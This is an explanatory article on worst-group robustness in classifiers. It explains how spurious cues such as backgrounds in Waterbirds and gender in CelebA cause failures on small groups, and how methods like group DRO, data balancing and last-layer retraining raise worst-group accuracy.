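# Worst-Group Robustness: How Classifiers Perform on Underrepresented and Unknown Subgroups

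## What does it mean for a classifier to fail a group?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "waterbird" or "landbird", or an online comment "toxic" or "non-toxic". Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of test cases it classifies correctly. But a classifier can be wrong on most of a small group of test cases and still have a high average. Researchers in worst-group robustness, a branch of machine learning, therefore measure accuracy for each group and try to raise the lowest score.

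The usual explanation for such a failure is that the classifier has learned a shortcut. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) gives the example of toxic comments. In the training data, mentions of certain races or religions often go together with toxicity. A model that learns this association will misjudge harmless comments that mention the same people. The abuse is the core feature, the property that the classifier is meant to use. The mention of a religion is a spurious attribute, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, and the link can fail elsewhere.

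In most of this literature, a group is one combination of a class label and a spurious attribute, such as "non-toxic comment that mentions a religion". A group label records which group an example belongs to. Group labels can take a lot of work to produce, since someone has to read each comment and mark every identity it mentions. A dataset may therefore have them for its training examples, for the smaller validation set that developers use to tune settings, for both, or for neither.

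The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{ERM} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, and the loss ℓ a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example has the same weight, so a group with 1% of the examples has 1% of the say. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) ignores the sizes. If Acc(a, y) is the accuracy of a classifier f on test cases with attribute a and label y, then

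$$WGA(f) = \min_{(a,y)} Acc_{a,y}(f)$$

Average accuracy, by contrast, is the sum of the same group accuracies, each multiplied by the share of its group in the data.

### Waterbirds

The standard teaching example is an artificial dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), made by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled waterbirds, and all other species are labeled landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the wrong one.

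The table lists the resulting groups alongside those of CelebA, a second dataset described below. The counts come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the last column gives Liu and colleagues' measurements for ordinary ERM models.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 99.3% |
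| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 96.3% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 72.6% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 | 95.1% |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 | 99.3% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 | 89.1% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 | 47.2% |

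A classifier could ignore the bird and predict waterbird when the background is water and landbird when it is land. It would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Its accuracy would be 100% on the two groups whose background matches the bird and 0% on the other two, so its WGA would be zero, even though it would look like a decent bird classifier from its average accuracy alone.

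Sagawa and colleagues built the test set with different proportions from the training set, putting half of each class on each background. With the 95/5 pairing, the test set would have held about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642, too few for a stable estimate. The background rule classifies exactly half of these balanced images correctly. To report an "average accuracy" comparable with training, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the rule back to 95%. They also balanced the validation set, but they stress that a developer would not normally have a balanced one, because a validation set split off at random from the training data would be just as skewed.

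Real networks do better than the background rule, since they pick up something about the bird as well. Even so, the ERM model of Liu and colleagues misclassifies more than a quarter of the birds on the wrong background. Its average hardly registers this:

0.730 × 99.3 + 0.220 × 96.3 + 0.038 × 73.3 + 0.012 × 72.6 ≈ 97.3%

If the same model got every single waterbird on land wrong, the average would drop by less than one point, to 96.5%. Nor does the average settle how bad the worst group is. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM network to convergence with standard settings and also reached 97.3% on average, but their worst group stood at 60.0%, more than twelve points below the 72.6% in the table. (Liu and colleagues had tuned their model for worst-group accuracy on the validation set.)

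*MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are labeled "waterbird" because of similar species names, and that some background images are unsuitable. The paper offers a corrected version of the dataset.

### CelebA

CelebA is a large collection of celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no annotations. The usual task is to predict whether the person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender, recorded as male or female. The correlation between hair color and gender occurs naturally in the photographs. Blond men make up 0.85% of the 162,770 training images.

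The dataset's structure resembles that of Waterbirds less than the common presentation suggests. The analogous rule, "women are blond, men are not", is right for only 55% of the training images, while a rule that never answers "blond" is right for 85%. The first rule does poorly because gender is informative in one direction only. About 2% of the men are blond, so "man" is very strong evidence for "not blond", but about 24% of the women are blond, so "woman" is weak evidence about hair color. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) notes that ERM models come to use "male" as a sign of "not blond". Their accuracy is 47.2% on blond men but 95.1% on non-blond women, who break the supposed pairing just as much and are the largest group in the training set.

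A common measure of bias strength is hard to apply to CelebA. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) equates the strength of a spurious correlation with the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the spurious attribute. For Waterbirds this accuracy is 95%, which reflects how well the attribute predicts the label. For CelebA the best such classifier scores 85% by giving the same answer for everyone, so its score reflects how common that answer is, not the strength of the correlation. *SpurLens* (2025) also describes CelebA's labels as noisy, and where a recent model disagreed with them, the true hair color was often ambiguous even to people.

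### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

In both datasets, the problem appears when the proportions of the groups change between training and use, which is called subpopulation shift. It differs from domain shift, in which the inputs come from a new source. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives an example of domain shift in which a classifier is trained on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from a fourth.

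Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sort subpopulation shifts into four basic kinds. Their starting point is to treat an input x as a core feature plus an attribute a, and to split the probability of a label into three factors with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(core \mid y)}{P(core)} \times \frac{P(a \mid y, core)}{P(a \mid core)} \times P(y)$$

The core factor is the legitimate evidence, which Yang and colleagues assume stays the same between training and use. The attribute factor compares how often the attribute occurs with this label to how often it occurs overall. The class factor, P(y), is how common the label is. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds in the training set have a water background, compared with 26% of all training images. If we ignore the bird, a water background multiplies the probability of "waterbird" by about 3.7, from 23% to 85%. When backgrounds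 are balanced, the multiplier should be 1, so a model that has learned the training proportions will be badly overconfident.

A spurious correlation occurs when an attribute is associated with a label in training but not in use. One dataset Yang and colleagues use to study this combines chest X-rays from two hospital collections so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one and 90% of the healthy patients come from the other. A model can then score well by recognizing the hospital.

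Attribute imbalance means some attribute values are much rarer than others in the training data, whether or not they help predict the label. When the larger of those two X-ray collections is grouped by race, gender and diagnosis, the largest group has 68,575 images and the smallest has 7,846, or 2.6% of the total.

In class imbalance, one label is far less common than the other, as in a set of clinical notes used to predict whether a hospital patient will die. Training pushes the model toward predicting the common label for everyone.

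Attribute generalization, the fourth kind, involves attribute values that never appear with a given class in training. Yang and colleagues took an image collection with 60 classes in six settings, including grass, rock and dim light, and removed from training every pairing of class and setting with fewer than 75 images. The model is tested on those pairings without having been trained on them, so it has to rely on the core feature.

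Real datasets mix these. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having the first three, and CelebA as having a spurious correlation and class imbalance.

### Rare groups without a misleading cue

The classification matters because a classifier can do worst on a group even when no shortcut is involved. If 2% of the landbird photographs and 2% of the waterbird photographs were taken at dusk, dusk would be unrelated to the label, so a classifier would gain nothing by using it as a cue. But the classifier would still have seen few birds in poor light and might do badly on them. Training on more photographs taken at dusk might fix this, while removing shortcuts would not.

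The standard benchmarks provide some evidence of this. Liu and colleagues collected the training examples that a briefly trained ERM model got wrong. Blond men were heavily overrepresented among these errors, as expected. But blond women also appeared 5.4 times as often as in the training data, and waterbirds on water 2.4 times as often, even though the spurious attribute predicts the correct label in both groups. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happens because the labels are rare, since only 15% of the CelebA training images are blond and only 23% of the birds are waterbirds. The accuracies in the table are consistent with this hypothesis, as accuracy is six points lower for blond women than for non-blond women.

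A group's small size also does not mean that a classifier will do worst on it. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs that a model labels by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Negation words such as "never" are associated with contradiction. The smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 training examples, consists of pairs where the second sentence contains a negation and follows from the first. The ERM model of Liu and colleagues classifies 80.4% of that group correctly but only 67.9% of the neutral pairs with a negation, its worst group.

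A spurious attribute does not always harm a classifier. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained small networks to distinguish squares, ovals and hearts, and varied how often each shape appeared in its own part of the image. On test images where position and shape were unrelated, networks trained with a strong link between the two fell toward chance accuracy, while those trained with a weak link did slightly better than networks trained with none. Uneven group counts are therefore a reason to measure performance on each group, but only that measurement shows whether the classifier fails one.

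### What the worst-group aim asks for

Besides concern for small groups, a reason to look at WGA is that it is the lowest average accuracy that any mix of the groups could produce. This is useful when the proportions of the groups in use are unknown. The average is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Sagawa and colleagues use the same argument for the loss, where the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group. The average accuracy of the Waterbirds model in the table could be anywhere from 72.6% to 99.3%, depending on the mix of groups. The guarantee covers only the listed groups and assumes that the cases within each group do not change.

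Someone who is sure that the group proportions will not change, and who cares only about the total number of errors, does not need worst-group robustness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to shifting groups reduces accuracy somewhat on the original distribution, and that this is a bad tradeoff for some uses.

Many fairness criteria require equal error rates, which a classifier can achieve by being equally bad for everyone. The worst-group aim is instead to raise the lowest group's score, even if gaps between groups remain. Yang and colleagues point out that this aim is the same as minimax fairness when a demographic attribute alone defines the groups.

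### Unknown bias structure

All of the above assumes that someone has listed the groups. The bias structure of a dataset is unknown when nobody has listed which attributes mislead the model, how strongly, or in which combinations. According to *Gradient Starvation* (2020), this is the case in most practical tasks, where reliance on a spurious attribute goes unrecognized. Even a careful observer would struggle to list some cues, such as the frequency patterns in images that Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) mention in *Out of Spuriousity*, which networks can exploit but people cannot see. Their results on CelebA show that measured worst-group accuracy depends on which attributes are listed. They trained an ERM model to classify hair color and scored the same model against several attributes in turn. The worst group was blond men (50.2% accuracy) when the attribute was gender, and blond people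 with a beard (37.5%, on only 64 test images) when it was beards. A developer who had thought only of gender would have reported 50.2% as the model's worst-group accuracy.

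## Why does ordinary training neglect small groups?

Ordinary training neglects small groups partly because ERM minimizes an average over the training data, in which a group with 1% of the data has only 1% of the weight. If a change to the classifier cuts that group's error rate by 50 percentage points, the average error falls by only half a point. A rise of just over half a point in the error rate on the other 99% of the data cancels the gain.

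### When the spurious cue is the best rule on average

Suppose that two classes are equally common and that a classifier sees two yes-or-no cues. The core cue points to the right class in 85% of cases and the spurious cue in 95%, and within each class the two cues err independently. The log-odds of a cue, the logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong, measure the strength of its evidence:

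$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94$$

The log-odds of independent cues add up, with opposite signs if the cues point to different classes. When the cues conflict, the sum favors the stronger one, here the spurious cue, so the rule with the best average accuracy always follows it. That rule is right in 77% of conflicts, because the spurious cue is right and the core cue wrong in 14.25% of all cases, while the reverse happens in 4.25%.

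| Rule | Average accuracy | Spurious cue points to the right class (95% of cases) | Spurious cue points to the wrong class (5% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule on average (follows the spurious cue) | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Core cue alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |

ERM would have a worst-group accuracy of zero in this example even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. But if the groups have equal weight, the spurious cue is right for half of the total weight, so its log-odds are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and the best rule uses only the core cue.

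Networks trained on Waterbirds do not fail this completely, partly because real cues vary in strength. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a network's scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird and for the background. A network can therefore classify a clearly visible gull correctly against a forest, but may misclassify a small or blurred one.

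Averaging is only part of the explanation. If the core cue were right in 99% of cases, its log-odds would be 4.60, and the rule with the best average accuracy would follow it. In Waterbirds the species determines the class, so a classifier that recognized every bird would gain nothing from the background. Other causes must keep ordinary training from producing that classifier.

### Simple cues crowd out complex ones

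One possible cause is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules before complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. They built examples with 50 coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. One coordinate needed a single straight boundary. In each of the others, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four pieces. To find out which coordinates the trained networks used, they shuffled the values of some coordinates across examples, breaking their link to the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones together had no effect.

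Networks trained on images of a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck likewise relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. In another version of the synthetic data, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple coordinate so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the complex ones still allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate. Minimizing average error does not explain this, because the complex coordinates allowed a lower average error.

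The digit-and-vehicle images are an extreme case, because the digit always predicts the label during training. Once a network uses the digit, its loss is close to zero and it has little left to learn from the vehicle. Even here, the claim that networks ignore the vehicle entirely is now in dispute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the top-ranked components of a trained network as its most important features, and finds that networks do respond to the vehicle.

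An imperfect spurious cue often delays learning of the core feature. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one example, the core feature was the parity of ten positions (whether the number of −1s is even or odd), and the spurious feature was the parity of four others. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with it. With unlimited fresh examples, they eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the two features agreed 99% of the time. On limited datasets, slower learning was associated with worse final performance.

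Qiu and colleagues also found that networks do not always learn spurious features before core ones. When features built up step by step, which they consider more typical of real data, networks learned both kinds at once. This matters for methods that look for minority examples among a network's early mistakes.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more quantitative account of when a network moves on to the core feature. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For N examples, the cost of using a rule p is, up to a constant,

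$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D(p) is the number of bits wasted per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a rule based on color takes 200 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The color rule is cheaper up to N = 1,800/0.2 = 9,000 examples, and the shape rule is cheaper beyond that.

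Marty and colleagues tested this on colored handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones and color was a spurious cue. They varied the strength and complexity of the cues and found a correlation of 0.976 between the dataset size at which the theory predicts a switch and the size at which trained networks switched. More data did not always help. When the images also carried watermarks that were hard to learn but highly predictive, networks used the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks at larger ones. In the two-cue example above, no amount of data would cause a switch to the core cue, because the spurious cue is more accurate. The theory assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, but real networks shift gradually from one rule to another.

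### Large networks memorize the exceptions

Modern networks are often overparameterized, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example, including those that contradict the rule the network has learned. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how this affects small groups. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA and weighted each example by one over its group's share of the data, so that all four groups had equal total weight. One blond man therefore counted as much as about 52 non-blond women.

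The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training, but it reached a WGA of 74.4% on test images. The widest networks made no training errors, and their WGA fell below 40%, even though their average accuracy was higher. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used a simpler kind of model. The best small model reached a WGA of 73.4%, while models with no training errors reached at most 57.6%. Without the weights, WGA was poor at every size.

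To fit every training example, a model has to memorize the exceptions to its rule, using details peculiar to each one. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favors the solution with the fewest exceptions to memorize. Among 1,000 training examples with the two cues described earlier, the core cue leaves 150 exceptions and the spurious cue only 50, so training would favor the spurious cue. They proved a version of this argument for linear classifiers, where training favors the solution with the smallest parameters among those that fit the training data. When the core feature is noisy and the spurious one is not, the squared size of the parameters grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the spurious feature. If it uses only the core feature, the squared size grows with the total number of examples.

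If this is right, discarding majority examples should help. With 50 examples on which the spurious cue is right and 50 on which it is wrong, the spurious cue leaves 50 exceptions and the core cue leaves about 15. Sagawa and colleagues balanced CelebA this way, keeping 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on those images reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, ten points higher than the best result from weighting examples in the full dataset.

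### Why weights stop working

Large networks barely respond to weights because of the shape of the usual loss. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds that of the other class. Once m is large, the loss on an example is approximately e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 52 is therefore equivalent to subtracting ln 52 ≈ 4 from the margin, which makes a big difference when margins are around 5. But a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, so the margins keep growing. At a margin of 500, a difference of 4 hardly matters. A linear classifier approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. The position of that boundary depends on where the examples are, not on their weights.

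In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) observed this in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal theory of this phenomenon.

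Early stopping preserves the influence of the importance weights by ending training while the margins are still small. L2 regularization does so by penalizing large parameters, which keeps the scores from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularization restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and does not penalize large parameters, did not. Byrd and Lipton see a practical problem with relying on regularization, because a weight's effect then depends on the regularization strength, and developers have no way to know which strength produces the intended correction.

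### How much does memorization explain?

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows that a spurious cue may do no lasting harm if the model doesn't memorize examples. In the paper's toy dataset, the spurious cue agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and was easier to learn than a fully reliable core cue. When the examples had no individual noise, the model learned the spurious cue first, then corrected its remaining errors by learning the core cue, and became accurate on both groups. When each example had its own noise, the model used the noise to memorize the minority examples. The training loss then went to zero, so training no longer pushed the model to learn the core cue. The good result without noise depends on the core cue being reliable. With the 85% reliable core cue of the earlier example, the model relies on the spurious cue even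 without memorization.

Some direct evidence of memorization comes from switching off units inside trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports switching off up to three units in a network trained on Waterbirds, the ones that each group's loss was most sensitive to. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the minority groups and by at most about 2 points in the majority groups. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a similar pattern on CelebA, where it took fewer removed units to flip the prediction for a minority example than for a majority one.

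But memorization cannot be the main reason You and colleagues' network failed. The network correctly classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water in the training set and 35.7% in the test set, so most of its test error on this group was already present in training. Memorization could explain the 12-point drop from training to test, which is much larger than the drop of less than 1.5 points in the majority groups.

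A July 2026 result challenges the advice to balance the data. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained tiny transformers to decide whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest integer. Among two-layer models with two attention heads, none of 30 runs learned the true rule perfectly when the shortcut was right half the time, but 77% did when it was right 90% of the time. Among one-layer models with a single head, the same change reduced the share of runs that learned the rule perfectly from 33% to 0%.

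Chou and Hoang suggest that once the shortcut classifies the majority correctly, those examples stop contributing to the updates, and the misclassified minority drives further learning. Their evidence for this mechanism is only correlational. Their result shows that balancing is not always best, but they did not test reweighting, and their label is an exact arithmetic rule, so the result provides little evidence about photographs of birds or faces.

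### The core feature is often there but underused

A network that performs poorly on a group may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on the usual images and on images of the birds against plain grey.

| Training images with matching background | WGA on usual test images | WGA on grey backgrounds |
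|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5% at recognizing birds, and even the network that had never trained on a bird against the wrong background did almost as well. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, which may account for some of their ability to recognize birds.

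Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without pretraining, on the digit-and-vehicle images and on two variants with an easier lower half. They froze each trained network and fitted a new linear classifier to its internal features, using group-balanced data. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new classifier recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the match was perfect, the original networks had a WGA of zero, but the new classifier could still recover the core feature in both easier variants, though not with high accuracy for cars and trucks. Shah and colleagues' finding thus holds when the spurious cue is both perfect and much simpler than the core feature, which may be rare in real datasets.

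In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods designed for worst-group robustness learn better features than ordinary training (ERM). On Waterbirds, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, while group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, reached 90.6%. After they refitted the last layer of both networks on balanced data, ERM reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the robust methods beat ERM by more than one or two points after this step. The robust methods' advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how the last layer weighs the features. Strong regularization did not improve the features on most of the datasets either, which fits the view that it helps by preserving the effect of group weights.

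Qiu and colleagues found that separate sets of neurons in their networks learned the core and the spurious feature, and that the spurious neurons remained even after the network had learned the core feature well. Refitting the last layer helped mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious neurons. Methods from 2026 build on these findings. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps the features of an ERM network fixed and adapts only its last layer.

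### Misleading cues and missing examples

The test with grey backgrounds also helps distinguish two failures that look the same in a worst-group score. If accuracy recovers when the misleading cue is removed, the network can recognize the core feature but the cue overrides it. Refitting the last layer on balanced data can correct much of this error. If accuracy stays low, the network may not have learned the core feature well enough for that group, and it needs more examples or better features. Weighting the groups equally is a poor substitute for new examples because the network still trains on the same images. In the Waterbirds training set, equal group weights make each of the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as 62 landbirds on land, but they don't add any images of waterbirds on land.

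Equal group sizes do not guarantee equal accuracy either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that simplicity bias can harm a group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group is harder for the model to learn than another. In that case, the harder group may need more examples than the easier one.

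## How much does it help to know the groups?

On four standard benchmarks, the best established method that uses group labels raises worst-group accuracy (WGA) by 9 to 28 percentage points over ordinary training (ERM), depending on the dataset. A developer can use the labels to change the training objective, change the mix of training examples, or refit the last layer of a trained network. The developer can also use them to choose which trained model to keep, and much of the gain comes from that choice.

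### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues adapted it to large networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on the training examples of group g, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

A weighted sum of the group losses is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, so this is the same as

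$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights q_g are non-negative and add up to one. Training alternates between the weights and the network. It raises the weights of groups with high losses,

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss. The step size η controls how fast the weights move.

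Suppose two groups have equal weights of 0.5 and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size η is 1. The numerators are 0.5 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.2 ≈ 1.66, so the new weights are 0.61/2.27 ≈ 0.27 and 1.66/2.27 ≈ 0.73. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would give 0.12 and 0.88. In practice, the gradient steps lower the second group's loss, and the weights move back once it falls below the first group's. Typical step sizes are much smaller. With η = 0.01, the first update would raise the second weight only from 0.5 to 0.5025. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found less stable.

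The group weights need to change during training because the rarest group is not always the hardest. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with fixed weights that give every group the same total influence. Fixed weights came close on Waterbirds (88.0% WGA against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI they reached only 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7%. The fixed weights had overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some set of fixed weights always gives the group DRO solution. For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, such weights may not exist.

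Group DRO works well only with strong regularization, as these WGA results from Sagawa and colleagues show.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

A large network trained with standard settings fits every training example, so its average and worst-group training losses are both close to zero and the choice of objective hardly matters. A regularized network cannot fit every example. ERM then leaves more of the errors in the small groups, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. The regularization penalties were 1,000 to 10,000 times the default. They did not help on MultiNLI, where early stopping worked instead.

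Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, the best value on the validation set, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

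### Simple balancing does nearly as well

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares group DRO with two simpler ways of using group labels. Subsampling randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. This leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 9,126 of the 206,175 MultiNLI sentence pairs. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples so that each group appears equally often in training on average.

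ERM reached an average WGA of 73.5% across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments (a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or non-toxic), compared with 78.4% for reweighting, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for group DRO. Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and neither reweighting nor subsampling passed 70%. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI differs because negation words help the classifier in only a small proportion of the data. About 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word.

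Training with subsampling was also about seven times faster than with group DRO, and the results were more stable over long runs. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first.

Idrissi and colleagues' most useful result comes from testing where group labels matter. They first used group labels in the validation set to choose each method's settings and stopping point, then repeated the choice using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives the average worst-group accuracy (WGA) over the four datasets.

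| How the model was chosen | ERM (no group labels in training) | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| By average validation accuracy | 57.9% | 68.4% | 65.6% |
| By worst-group validation accuracy | 73.5% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

ERM with group labels only in the validation set did better than group DRO with group labels only in the training set. Adding group labels to the training set as well as the validation set gained another five to seven points. Some of that gain is possible without group labels in the training set, because reweighting by class alone reached 76.2%. The first comparison is slightly artificial, since anyone with a group-labeled training set could set part of it aside for validation. But it suggests that a developer who can get only a few group labels should use them for validation first.

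### When discarding data helps

Discarding majority examples can help because a classifier that relies on the core cue then has fewer exceptions to memorize. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give a second reason, which applies to linear classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Such a boundary depends on the most extreme members of each group, and a larger sample contains more extreme ones. The largest of 3,498 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean on average, but the largest of 56 draws only about 2.3. The large group therefore pushes the boundary toward the small one, and making the groups equal in size removes this effect. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that balancing reduces the worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning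 that extreme values are fairly common. If all values lay within a narrow range, a few examples would reach its edge, and discarding data would help little.

Discarding data can also hurt when the developer balances classes instead of groups. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of balancing classes, which requires no group labels in training. In CelebA, the rare class (blond people) contains the rare group (blond men). Discarding non-blond people until the classes are equal keeps every blond man and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%, and WGA improves. In Waterbirds, one of the rare groups, landbirds on water, belongs to the common class. Balancing the classes discards more than two thirds of the landbirds, which cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and WGA falls. Balancing the groups would avoid this,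 because it never leaves one group smaller than another.

The alternative is to keep all the data and show the rare class more often, or give it more weight in the loss. LaBonte and colleagues found that on CelebA and CivilComments both methods raised WGA at first, but by the end of training did no better than no balancing. They attribute the decline to overfitting, since the network repeatedly sees the same few minority examples. A mixed method, which discards some of the common class and then samples equally from each class, performed best on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, discarding data until the classes were equal in size worked best.

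### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a cheaper use of group labels, building on the finding that ERM networks often learn the core feature but give it too little weight in the last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, without group labels.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels, usually the validation set, and subsample them so that all groups are the same size.
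4. Fit a new linear classifier to the frozen network's features for these examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data work significantly better than reusing the training set. This is likely because the network has already memorized its minority training examples, so their features look easier to classify than those of new images.

The method needs far fewer labels than group DRO. The whole Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, and a balanced subset has a little over 500. However, the validation set has balanced backgrounds, so it contains roughly 130 waterbirds on land, while a random split of the training data of the same size would have contained about 14.

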